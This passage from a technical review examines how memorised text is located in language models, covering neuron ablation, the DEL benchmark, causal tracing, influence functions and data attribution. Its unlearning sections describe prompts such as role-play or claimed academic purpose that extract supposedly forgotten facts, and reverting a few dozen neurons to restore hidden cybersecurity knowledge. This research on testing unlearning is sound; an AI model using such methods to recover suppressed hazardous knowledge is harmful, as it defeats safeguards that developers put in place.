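### Dropping neurons or training them

A researcher can drop a located neuron by setting its activation to zero, or train its weights further until the model stops reciting the memorised text. Chang and colleagues argue that dropping is the stricter test of a location, because training allows so much freedom in adjusting the weights that it can stop the recitation even when the location is wrong.

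Suppose neuron a adds 6 points to the raw score of the next memorised word, neuron b adds nothing, and the best alternative word has a score of 3.

| Change | Score of the memorised word | Word the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Memorised |
| Drop a | 0 | Alternative |
| Drop b | 6 | Memorised |
| Train b until it subtracts 4 | 2 | Alternative |

Only neuron a contributes to the recitation, and dropping each neuron in turn identifies it. Training stops the recitation by changing neuron b and leaves a as it was, so undoing the change to b would bring the word back. Stoehr and colleagues removed passages by training 0.1% of the weights, which is therefore weaker evidence about location than if they had removed the passages by setting those weights to zero.

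Dropping shares the usual weakness of ablation, since a neuron with a working backup goes unnoticed even with good controls.

### The DEL benchmark

In their DEL benchmark, Chang and colleagues drop neurons to erase passages that models memorised in ordinary training. They collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A passage qualified if, given its first 32 tokens, the model predicted at least 90% of the next 48 correctly and its own continuation differed from the original by at most 20 single-character changes. GPT-2 XL's training data is not public, so they searched for texts it was likely to have memorised and found 105, including quotations from Churchill, mailing addresses and digits of pi.

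They set aside five passages from each collection to tune the methods. For each remaining passage, they scored every feed-forward neuron on that passage alone and dropped the highest-scoring 0.1% or 0.5% in each layer. They then measured how many of the 48 tokens the model still predicted correctly when given the true preceding text, how many it predicted correctly in the other memorised passages, and its perplexity on 2,048 sequences of training text. The table gives the results for Pythia 6.9B with 0.5% of the neurons (about 2,500) dropped.

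| Score used to choose the neurons | Tokens lost from the target | Tokens lost from other memorised passages | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learned mask) | 57.7% | 14.7% | 0.52 |
| Slimming (learned mask) | 48.7% | 11.3% | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3% | 4.9% | 0.37 |
| Activation size | 26.8% | 8.1% | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Every score identified neurons that mattered much more for the target than for the other passages. But masking them never erased a whole passage, and with the best mask the model still predicted about 42% of the target's tokens correctly. It would probably have predicted some of those without memorising the passage. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a control model that had never trained on the inserted passages predicted about a quarter of their tokens. The learned mask may therefore have removed most of what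 memorisation added.

The damage to other passages is small on average but large in total. With Hard Concrete, the model lost about 28 of the target's 48 tokens and about 7 from each of the other 499 passages, or roughly 3,500 correct tokens across those passages. If a court ordered a developer to remove one book from a model, a method this imprecise would also garble many texts that the order didn't cover.

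Integrated gradients did only a third as much damage to the other passages as Hard Concrete, but they also removed much less of the target, so the lower damage doesn't show that they are more precise. A fairer comparison is between cases where the two methods removed similar amounts of the target, which happens when Hard Concrete drops 0.1% of the neurons and integrated gradients drop 0.5%.

| Model | Hard Concrete, 0.1% dropped: target / others | Integrated gradients, 0.5% dropped: target / others |
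|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 34.6% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 3.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.0% / 3.7% | 30.3% / 2.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 29.2% / 3.8% | 32.3% / 4.9% |

Neither method was consistently more precise in this comparison. Integrated gradients did less damage in Pythia 2.8B, and the methods differed little in the other two models after accounting for the larger loss from the target. But Hard Concrete needed only a fifth as many neurons, which is consistent with its better recall of planted neurons.

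Random neurons are also too weak a control. The activation-size score is calculated without considering the output, yet dropping the neurons it selected in Pythia 6.9B made the model lose more than three times as many tokens from the target as from the average other passage. Removing the neurons most active on a passage will tend to disturb that passage most, whether or not they hold its wording. Integrated gradients removed only 5.5 percentage points more of the target than activation size did. Their clearer advantage was doing less damage elsewhere.

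Neurons' individual effects again predicted their joint effects poorly. Single ablation did worse than Hard Concrete, even though it ranks neurons by the effect of dropping each one alone and the test also consists of dropping neurons. In GPT-2 XL, dropping its top 0.5% removed 46.1% of the target's tokens, compared with 57.1% for Hard Concrete, and the two methods did the same damage to other passages.

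Chang and colleagues also tested whether a passage depends mainly on one layer. They used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons to drop in GPT-2 XL, either all from one layer or spread over 47 layers. Spreading them out removed much more of the target passage than dropping them from any single layer except layer 1, where dropping them also badly damaged the other passages. In the main tests, they had excluded the lowest layer because dropping neurons there hurt every memorised passage.

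These results complicate the gradient studies of GPT-Neo and Pythia, which found that the lower layers stood out. The lowest layers clearly matter for recitation, but in GPT-2 XL they seem to matter whichever passage the model recites. Chang and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly process basic information about any text.

### Passages that share neurons

The damage to other passages tended to fall on related ones. When Chang and colleagues dropped the neurons for one mailing address in GPT-2 XL, the model also lost many tokens from other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in the same way. Either the method failed to find the neurons specific to each passage, or the model uses the same neurons for several related passages. The other scores produced similar patterns, which slightly favours real sharing, although all the scores could have a common bias.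 Chang and colleagues also noticed that some web pages quote several famous poems and books, so the model may have learned those texts together.

Research on factual recall has found clear cases of neurons shared between facts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Removing this neuron to make the model forget the program would probably weaken the other fact too. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts.

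A method could find exactly the neurons a passage depends on and still fail the removal test if the model also uses those neurons for other passages. Removing only the target passage would be strong evidence that the method had found its location. Damage to other passages is harder to interpret, because the attribution score could be wrong or the model might not store the passage separately.

### Causal tracing and editing

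Many researchers have judged locations by editing them instead. If changing a few weights makes a model give a new answer, they reason, the old answer was probably there. Meng and colleagues, who introduced the editing method ROME in 2022, supported their choice of weights with a procedure called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is":

1. Run the model normally and record its internal vectors at every token and layer.
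2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Ireland", so that it can no longer tell which country the prompt is about.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded vectors.

The tracing effect of that vector is:

effect = p(answer with noise and one vector restored) − p(answer with noise)

If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.8 normally, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after restoring one vector, the effect of restoring that vector is 0.4. A large effect means the vector carries enough information about Ireland to recover much of the answer's lost probability. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the second input is a noisy copy of the first.

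In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where editing works. If a large tracing effect marks the layer that stores a fact, editing that layer should succeed more often than editing others. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, editing success was uncorrelated with localisation.

This doesn't necessarily mean that causal tracing is wrong, because tracing follows information through the model, while editing changes weights. The restored vector contains everything that earlier layers have added at that token, so a large effect in layer 8 could come from weights anywhere in layers 1 to 8. Editing is also a weak test of where the old answer is stored, for the same reason that training neuron b was. An edit can add a new answer at any point from which it can reach the output, and if the new answer is strong enough, it will override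 the old one wherever that came from.

The finding does undermine arguments that infer a location from a successful edit, such as Dai and colleagues' rewriting of value vectors in BERT.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied localised unlearning, which updates only selected weights to try to preserve the model's other knowledge. They found that effective unlearning doesn't require one particular set of weights, which suggests the same conclusion. Like the results on editing, this finding concerns methods that train the selected weights, so it leaves open whether setting different sets of weights to zero would work equally well.

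### Choosing parts by what they do

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) defends localisation by arguing that researchers have often looked for the wrong kind of component. To say which sport an athlete plays, a model has to look up the sport from the athlete's name and then turn the result into an answer. A method that scores components by their effect on the output may select those that produce the answer. Changing those components could stop the model from answering one form of the question but leave the lookup intact for other forms.

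Guo and colleagues therefore trained only the components involved in the lookup. They report that, compared with unlearning that chose components in other ways, this unlearning held up better when the question's format changed, better resisted attempts to teach the facts again, and had fewer side effects. So choosing the right location can matter even when it isn't strictly necessary for stopping an answer. But they studied facts, and no one has yet identified an equally clear lookup step for a 50-token passage.

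In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, also from 2024, Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 ways of reducing verbatim memorisation. Their own method, BalancedSubnet, removed memorised text with the least harm to the model's other abilities. It switches weights off, so it is closer to dropping neurons than to retraining them. However, it removes many passages together, so its success in Merullo and colleagues' tests did not show where any one passage is stored.

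### Content that is hidden but not removed

DEL measures whether the model can still predict the rest of a passage from the opening it saw in training. A model that fails could still store the text and produce it from a different prompt, as GPT-Neo 125M often did when Huang and colleagues altered the prompt. Most of the newer evidence comes from work on facts rather than passages, and on unlearning methods that retrain the model.

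In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained Llama 3.2 3B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then used four unlearning methods to remove the 40 questions and answers about two of these authors. Forget Quality, a standard measure, compares the resulting model with one that never trained on those two authors. The four methods scored between 0.765 and 0.999, where 1 is the best score.

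Another language model then wrote eight kinds of prompt for each question, such as role-play or a claim of academic purpose, and rewrote those that failed. A judge model gave each answer a leakage score from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. On average, 72.8% to 84.3% of the answers leaked, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

These rates probably overstate how much the models had kept. Gupta and colleagues compare them with the rates for the model before unlearning, but not with those for a model that had never learned about the authors and could only guess. One recovered answer was that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. The judge also made mistakes. A person who checked ten answers disagreed with it on three, two of which were false answers that it had counted as leaks. In one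 of these, the model described the author's parents as an architect and a journalist, but in the training data they were a florist and a game developer.

Still, some leaks could hardly have been guesses. One model reproduced a long sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise had shaped an author's style. Elaborate prompts were largely unnecessary, since prompts that simply asked for a full factual answer had leak rates of 77.5% to 82.5%. Either the judge counted too many answers as leaks, or Forget Quality fails to detect answers that the model still gives to a direct question.

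A more convincing test recovers the facts without giving the model any information about them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) made a model unlearn a different set of authors and used the resulting change in its internal vectors to build a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to those vectors as the model runs. Adding it to the original unlearned model brought back some of the facts that model was supposed to have lost. The steering vector was built from other authors and couldn't have supplied those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

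Seemingly forgotten content can sometimes be recovered without access to the model's internals. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that supposedly forgotten facts were often easier to recover through questions that combine several facts than through direct questions. *Position* (2026), a review of such evidence, notes that quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, can also reveal content that a model seemed to have lost.

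### How unlearning hides an answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) gives details of the experiments in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*.

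In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

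Four of the methods, including SimNPO, seemed to let the model compute the answer and then suppress it in the last layers. They did this by strengthening neurons that were already active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some of the correct answers rank first again. These neurons resemble b in the worked example, because changing them blocked an answer that came from elsewhere. A researcher who looked for the knowledge where unlearning had changed the model most would have found the neurons that suppress the answer instead.

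Two other methods produced the block by shifting the model's internal vectors in a single direction. After the researchers removed that shift, the share of questions for which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

新智元 also describes a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger that supports the same conclusion without looking inside the model. They retrained an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on other facts that it couldn't infer from those. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

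A model can also lose access to facts without any attempt at unlearning. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studies models that seemed to forget old facts while learning new ones. It distinguishes a loss of access to all the old facts together from a slower erosion of each fact. In some settings, further training on the new facts made the old ones accessible again. An early drop in recall may therefore be weak evidence that the facts are gone.

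Researchers can search for an input that restores access to the original content. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) proposes training a short prefix of artificial word vectors that makes an edited model more likely to give its original answers. The same prefix has to work for many facts, which makes it harder for the prefix to store the answers itself. Even so, the strongest evidence would come from testing the prefix on facts not used to train it.

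For localisation, these results are another reason to drop neurons rather than train them. Permanently deleting a neuron's weights leaves nothing in that neuron to recover, whereas training can leave the content in place and block it. This may be why pruning held up better than retraining in Huang and colleagues' tests. But deletion doesn't affect copies elsewhere in the network, and DEL did not test for them with other prompts.

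### States the model never normally enters

Later layers were trained on the combinations of activations that real text produces, and ablating thousands of neurons may create a combination that no text would. The model might then fail to reproduce the passage because those layers receive unfamiliar input, even if the ablated neurons did not hold the passage.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens with activation patching. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and their activations on real text always lie inside a circle of radius 1 around some centre. One text puts the pair at (1, 0), measured from the centre, and another at (0, 1). A researcher who takes the first neuron's value from one text and the second neuron's from the other gets (1, 1). Its distance from the centre is:

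√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

The patched state lies outside the circle, although each value is normal for its own neuron. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patching will produce such states for a region of almost any shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes, because it contains every combination of normal values. They also find unnatural states when using three common intervention methods, including sparse autoencoders.

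An unnatural state is sometimes harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps the unusual part v of a vector to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the rest of the model computes exactly what it would have without v. But the state may also activate a pathway that is never active on real text. This can even produce the behaviour a researcher hoped to see, which would seem to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal operation.

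Grant and colleagues did not test dropping neurons, but a zero activation can be just as unnatural as a patched one. If a neuron's activation is between 2 and 4 on all real text, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they have never received. In DEL, the other memorised passages only partly control for this. The dropped neurons scored highly on the target, often because they were strongly active there, so zeroing them probably pushes the model further from its normal state on the target than on other passages. This could explain some of the selectivity found even when neurons were scored by activation size.

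Replacing each activation with its average over other text would keep every neuron within or near its usual range. That may not be enough, because normal values can still form an abnormal combination, as in the circle example. Grant and colleagues train one patching method with an added term that keeps its altered vectors close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the problem without making the intervention less accurate. Dropping neurons involves no such training, but a researcher could still control for the disturbance by separately dropping neurons that are equally active on the target but score low, and checking that this moves the later layers' vectors about as far from normal. If the model still recited the passage, disturbance alone could not explain why it stopped when the high-scoring neurons were dropped.

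## Do scores for training examples agree with retraining?

To find out which documents a model learned a passage from, researchers score its training examples, because even a perfect map of its weights would not identify those documents. They can test the scores directly by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model and checking whether its output changes. But retraining a large model usually takes too much compute.

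### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of removing one example. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise R, the average loss over n examples. The derivation has four steps:

1. Give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training now minimises R + ε × (loss on z).
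2. At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. At the old minimum, the gradient of R alone was zero.
3. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of R changes by about HΔ. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Multiply Δ by the gradient of the loss on a test text to get the change in that loss.

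Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted rise in the test loss is:

influence(z, test) = (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Suppose the model is a single number θ that predicts 100 training numbers, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to the average of the numbers, say 3, and H is 1. One training number is 6 and the test number is 5, so their gradients are 3 − 6 = −3 and 3 − 5 = −2. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would raise the test loss by (1/100) × (−2) × (−3) = 0.060. The true rise is 0.061. With only four training numbers and the same average, the prediction would be 1.5 and the true rise 2.5, because the formula is less accurate for a change as large as removing a quarter of the data.

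The Hessian accounts for the other training examples, which limit how far the weights move when one example is removed. For the same gradient, a weight moves much less if many examples depend on it than if only a few do. A full Hessian for GPT-Neo 125M would have about 16 quadrillion entries, so nobody can compute the formula exactly for a language model.

### Self-influence

When the test text is z itself, the formula estimates how much worse the model would do on z if training had left z out. This quantity, called self-influence, is a gradient-based estimate of counterfactual memorisation. Koh and Liang used it to find labelling errors. They gave the wrong label to 10% of the 4,147 emails in a spam-filter training set, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. This repaired the dataset faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first.

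Self-influence can fail badly when a model has memorised an example almost perfectly. Suppose one weight w affects only one example, and the model gives the right answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). With a small penalty pulling w towards zero, training ends at w = 4.6, where the probability is 0.99. Retraining without the example would give w = 0 and a probability of 0.5.

| Quantity | Predicted change if the example is removed | True change |
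|---|---|---|
| Loss on the example | +0.008 | +0.68 |
| Log-odds of the right answer | −0.83 | −4.6 |

The predicted change in the loss is about 80 times too small, because the gradient has almost vanished at a probability of 0.99. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), don't level off as the probability approaches 1, so their predicted change is only 5.5 times too small. Both errors come from the approximation, which extrapolates from a tiny change in the example's weight to its complete removal. A low self-influence score is therefore poor evidence that a model has not memorised a text.

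TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, partly avoids the problem by using checkpoints from earlier in training. One step of plain gradient descent on z lowers the test loss by about the learning rate times the product of the two gradients, so TracIn adds up these products:

TracIn(z, test) = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × ∇L(z) · ∇L(test))

With a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 3), one checkpoint contributes 0.01 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 3) = 0.05. When z is also the test text, the early checkpoints contribute most, because the model has not yet learned z and the gradient for z is still large. TracIn is similar to the method Eichin and colleagues used to divide up loss changes in Pythia, but coarser. Both methods describe the training that took place, but neither estimates what would have happened without z. z can therefore get a high score even if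 the model would have learned the text from another copy.

### Approximations for large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each weight matrix as independent of the others. Within a matrix, it combines directions in the input activations with directions in the output gradients, much as Merullo and colleagues did to separate memorised text, but it measures the curvature of each combination from sampled gradients. Inverting the Hessian then becomes a simple division, and the score is proportional to:

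sum over directions of (test gradient × training gradient) / (curvature + λ)

The damping term λ prevents division by numbers close to zero. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in the layer. Suppose both gradients are 1 along two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. Without damping, the directions contribute 0.1 and 10. With λ at a tenth of the average, they contribute 0.10 and 1.65. Damping therefore shrinks the contribution of flat (low-curvature) directions most. Merullo and colleagues' edits suggest that recitation depends heavily on these directions, so EK-FAC scores might underrate the sources of memorised text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

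TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector by multiplying it by a random matrix. It then treats the network as a linear model of these vectors and averages the results over several trained models.

### Retraining many models at once

Leave-one-out retraining needs new models for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the training images. An image's memorisation score is the difference in average accuracy on that image between models trained with it and models trained without it. The same difference measured on a test image is the training image's influence on that test image. Zhang and colleagues later used the same design and memorisation score for their 400 language models.

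With 2,000 models, about 1,400 would have trained on a given image and 600 would not. For an image that models classify correctly half the time, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two groups would be about 0.02, so the method can detect strong memorisation but not an influence of 0.01. Feldman and Zhang found that removing highly memorised images lowered accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. They concluded that memorising unusual examples helps a classifier label similar ones later.

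The computation required limits this approach to small models. According to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), retraining-based methods typically need tens of thousands of models for reliable results.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only one training run with saved checkpoints. It borrows a design from economics called difference-in-differences:

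memorisation = (change in log probability of texts the model has just trained on) − (change over the same steps for texts it has not trained on)

If the first group's average log probability per token rises from −2.5 to −2.0 and the second group's rises from −2.6 to −2.4, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Subtracting the second group's change removes the model's general improvement at predicting text. The result is valid only if both groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is plausible when the order of the training data is random. Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia and found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and that it depended on the learning rate and the order of the data. The method gives averages for groups of texts, so it can't identify the source of one passage.

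### Early comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched leave-one-out retraining for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a neural network with 2,616 weights, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 most influential training images.

Larger networks gave less encouraging results. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) took the 40 training images with the highest influence on a test image. For each one, they continued training the finished model without that image. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for the test image with the highest loss.

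| Network, roughly from small to large | Digits (MNIST), with weight decay | Digits, without | Photographs (CIFAR-10), with weight decay | Photographs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Agreement fell as networks grew. Weight decay improved agreement for digits but had mixed effects for photographs. Agreement also depended heavily on the test image, with rank correlations for the small network ranging from 0.38 to 0.92.

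On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was a reliable standard there. When they continued training for two passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing a single image would probably change the loss much less, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

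### What influence functions approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts. Three arise because retraining and influence functions measure the effects of different changes:

- Retraining starts from the original random weights, but an influence function describes changes around the finished model. A neural network can reach many different solutions, so the two can end up far apart.
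- Damping keeps the weights close to their current values, whereas retraining has no such restriction.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. If the researcher removes an example and continues training, part of the change comes from the extra training.

The other two parts are approximation errors. The formula assumes that an example's effect is proportional to its weight, and software can only estimate the product with the inverse Hessian.

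Bae and colleagues then defined the change that influence functions do approximate and called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing it involves making the finished model worse on the chosen example while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, they removed 20 random examples one at a time and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of real change. The table gives the rank correlations.

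| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining are lower than most of those in Basu and colleagues' study, probably because a random example has less effect than one of the 40 most influential, so noise matters more. Across all the tasks studied, including a small language model, the three differences in what is measured outweighed the approximation errors.

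Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and that the PBRF is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. It is less suited to finding where a memorised sequence came from. The PBRF describes making a finished model worse on one text while preserving everything else, which resembles unlearning. A publisher who wants to know whether the model would have recited a book without training on a certain copy needs to predict the behaviour of a model trained without that copy.

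### Results for language models

Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF rather than against retraining. On an 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC scores agreed with the PBRF about as well as scores from a much slower standard method, and better than a plain product of gradients.

Grosse and colleagues then searched at least 10 million training sequences for those that most influenced a given output. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. But no single sequence had a very large effect. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the sequence would make the whole output about 10% more probable. They conclude that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of sequences. Their examples were mostly answers to questions and requests,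 so this conclusion doesn't apply directly to recited passages. Even a recited passage could have a small score for each copy if the model already gives the passage a high probability.

Influence was also spread about evenly across the layers on average, which fits the view that learned content isn't stored in a single place. But Grosse and colleagues scored only the feed-forward weights, so they would have missed anything the model learned through attention.

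*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks tested. Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged. They also object, more fundamentally, that changing a model's weights need not change its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which compares deleting influential examples with rewriting them, cites their work among several studies that found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of real changes to the data.

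### Predicting the results of many retrainings

Removing one example often has too small an effect to measure, so researchers now usually remove many at once. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which they calculate in four steps:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, for example 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on a test text.
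3. Predict each loss by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, and average it over many test texts.

Suppose examples A, B and C are predicted to lower the test loss by 3, 1 and 0. The predicted reductions are 4 for the subset {A, B}, 3 for {A, C} and 1 for {B, C}. If the retrained models have losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.6, the LDS is 1 because the predicted order is right, even though the predicted differences between subsets are far too large.

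Training randomness limits the LDS that any method can reach. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) reviews how the order of the data and the optimiser's internal state alter the final model. If the choice of subset produces a variance of 1 in the test loss and random differences between training runs produce a variance of 3, even a perfect prediction of each subset's average loss would have a Pearson correlation of only √(1/4) = 0.5 with the results of single runs. Averaging ten runs per subset would raise this limit to 0.88. A low LDS can therefore reflect noise in the retrained models as well as poor attribution scores.

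Scores for language models have often been low. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that its method scored at best 0.11 on Pythia-14M after a wide search over settings.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, obtained much higher scores by changing both the question and the method. They fixed the initial weights and data order, so that only the choice of examples could alter the result. They then computed the influence function for the actual training run instead of approximating it around the finished model. MAGIC starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final weights and works backwards through training. At each step, it reloads the saved state, calculates how the weight given to each example in that batch affected the test loss, and passes the gradient back to the previous step.

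When a random 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, was removed, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses after retraining. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the best existing method. MAGIC became less accurate as the share of removed data rose towards 20%, because the loss changes in proportion to the examples' weights only when the changes in weight are small.

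Ilyas and Engstrom show that MAGIC can predict the results of retraining accurately even though it still assumes proportionality, so that assumption can't explain why the older methods did so badly when only 1% of the data was missing. The bigger problem was that the older methods described changes around the finished model instead of changes to the training run, which supports Bae and colleagues' diagnosis.

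For each test text, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The training procedure also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not. MAGIC's high scores come from tests that measured loss on new texts after random deletions, so they do not show that it would find the sources of memorised text. When a model already predicts a sequence almost perfectly, removing the sequence's only source can change the loss abruptly, as in the example with w = 4.6, and even an exact gradient would miss most of that change.

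### Tracing facts to their sources

Fact tracing is a test that takes less compute than retraining. The researcher picks a fact that the model can reproduce and checks whether the highest-scoring training documents contain it. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25, a standard text-search formula, did better on this test than gradient-based scores. BM25 ranks documents without using the model, by counting the words they share with the query and giving more weight to rare words.

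*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) later traced facts for an 8-billion-parameter model through more than 160 billion tokens of training text. BM25 was still better at finding documents that stated a fact, but the paper's gradient method, TrackStar, was better at finding documents that affected the model's answer. Some of those documents only reinforced a general expectation, such as which names are common. So when a gradient method fails to find the document that states a fact, the score may be wrong, or the model may have relied on other documents. Searching for copies of a recited passage involves a similar ambiguity, although a model is less likely to produce a long passage by guessing.

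Gradient length is one confounder. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. An unusual training text has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the test gradient, while the true source has a gradient of length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9. The dot product with the test gradient is 1.0 for the unusual text and 0.45 for the source, so the unusual text ranks first. TrackStar corrects for this by dividing each gradient by its length, but this also discards information, since an example with a large gradient does move the weights more.

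Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, examined other confounders in a controlled setting. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned a function's value only from the documents about that function. For each fact with N source documents, they measured what share of those documents were among the N highest-scoring documents.

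TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK also found almost none of the sources when the researchers added documents that were worded like the test question but described an irrelevant function. BM25 did well throughout, but it had an advantage because each function had a unique name.

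Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. A document's score averages over all its tokens, and each token's gradient is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The tokens that carry a learned fact therefore contribute least to the score, because the model predicts them confidently. For example, the factor is 0.01 for a learned value with a probability of 0.99, but 0.8 for an irrelevant word with a probability of 0.2.

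They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, which removes the factor 1 − p, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with misleading documents, a plain product of gradients found 1% of the sources. Changing the loss alone raised this to 35%, selecting tokens alone raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The documents and the model stayed the same, so the original failure came from the approximation.

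Retraining supported the change of loss. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents on Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, retrained the model eight times with different random seeds and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. Changing the loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Selecting tokens made little difference here. The tests covered only one-token answers, but the correction should matter at least as much for memorised sequences, where nearly every token has a high probability.

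Such a removal test also needs a comparison with random removal, because a model trained on less data may do worse whichever documents are missing. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) includes this comparison in its retraining tests on GPT-2.

### Near-duplicates

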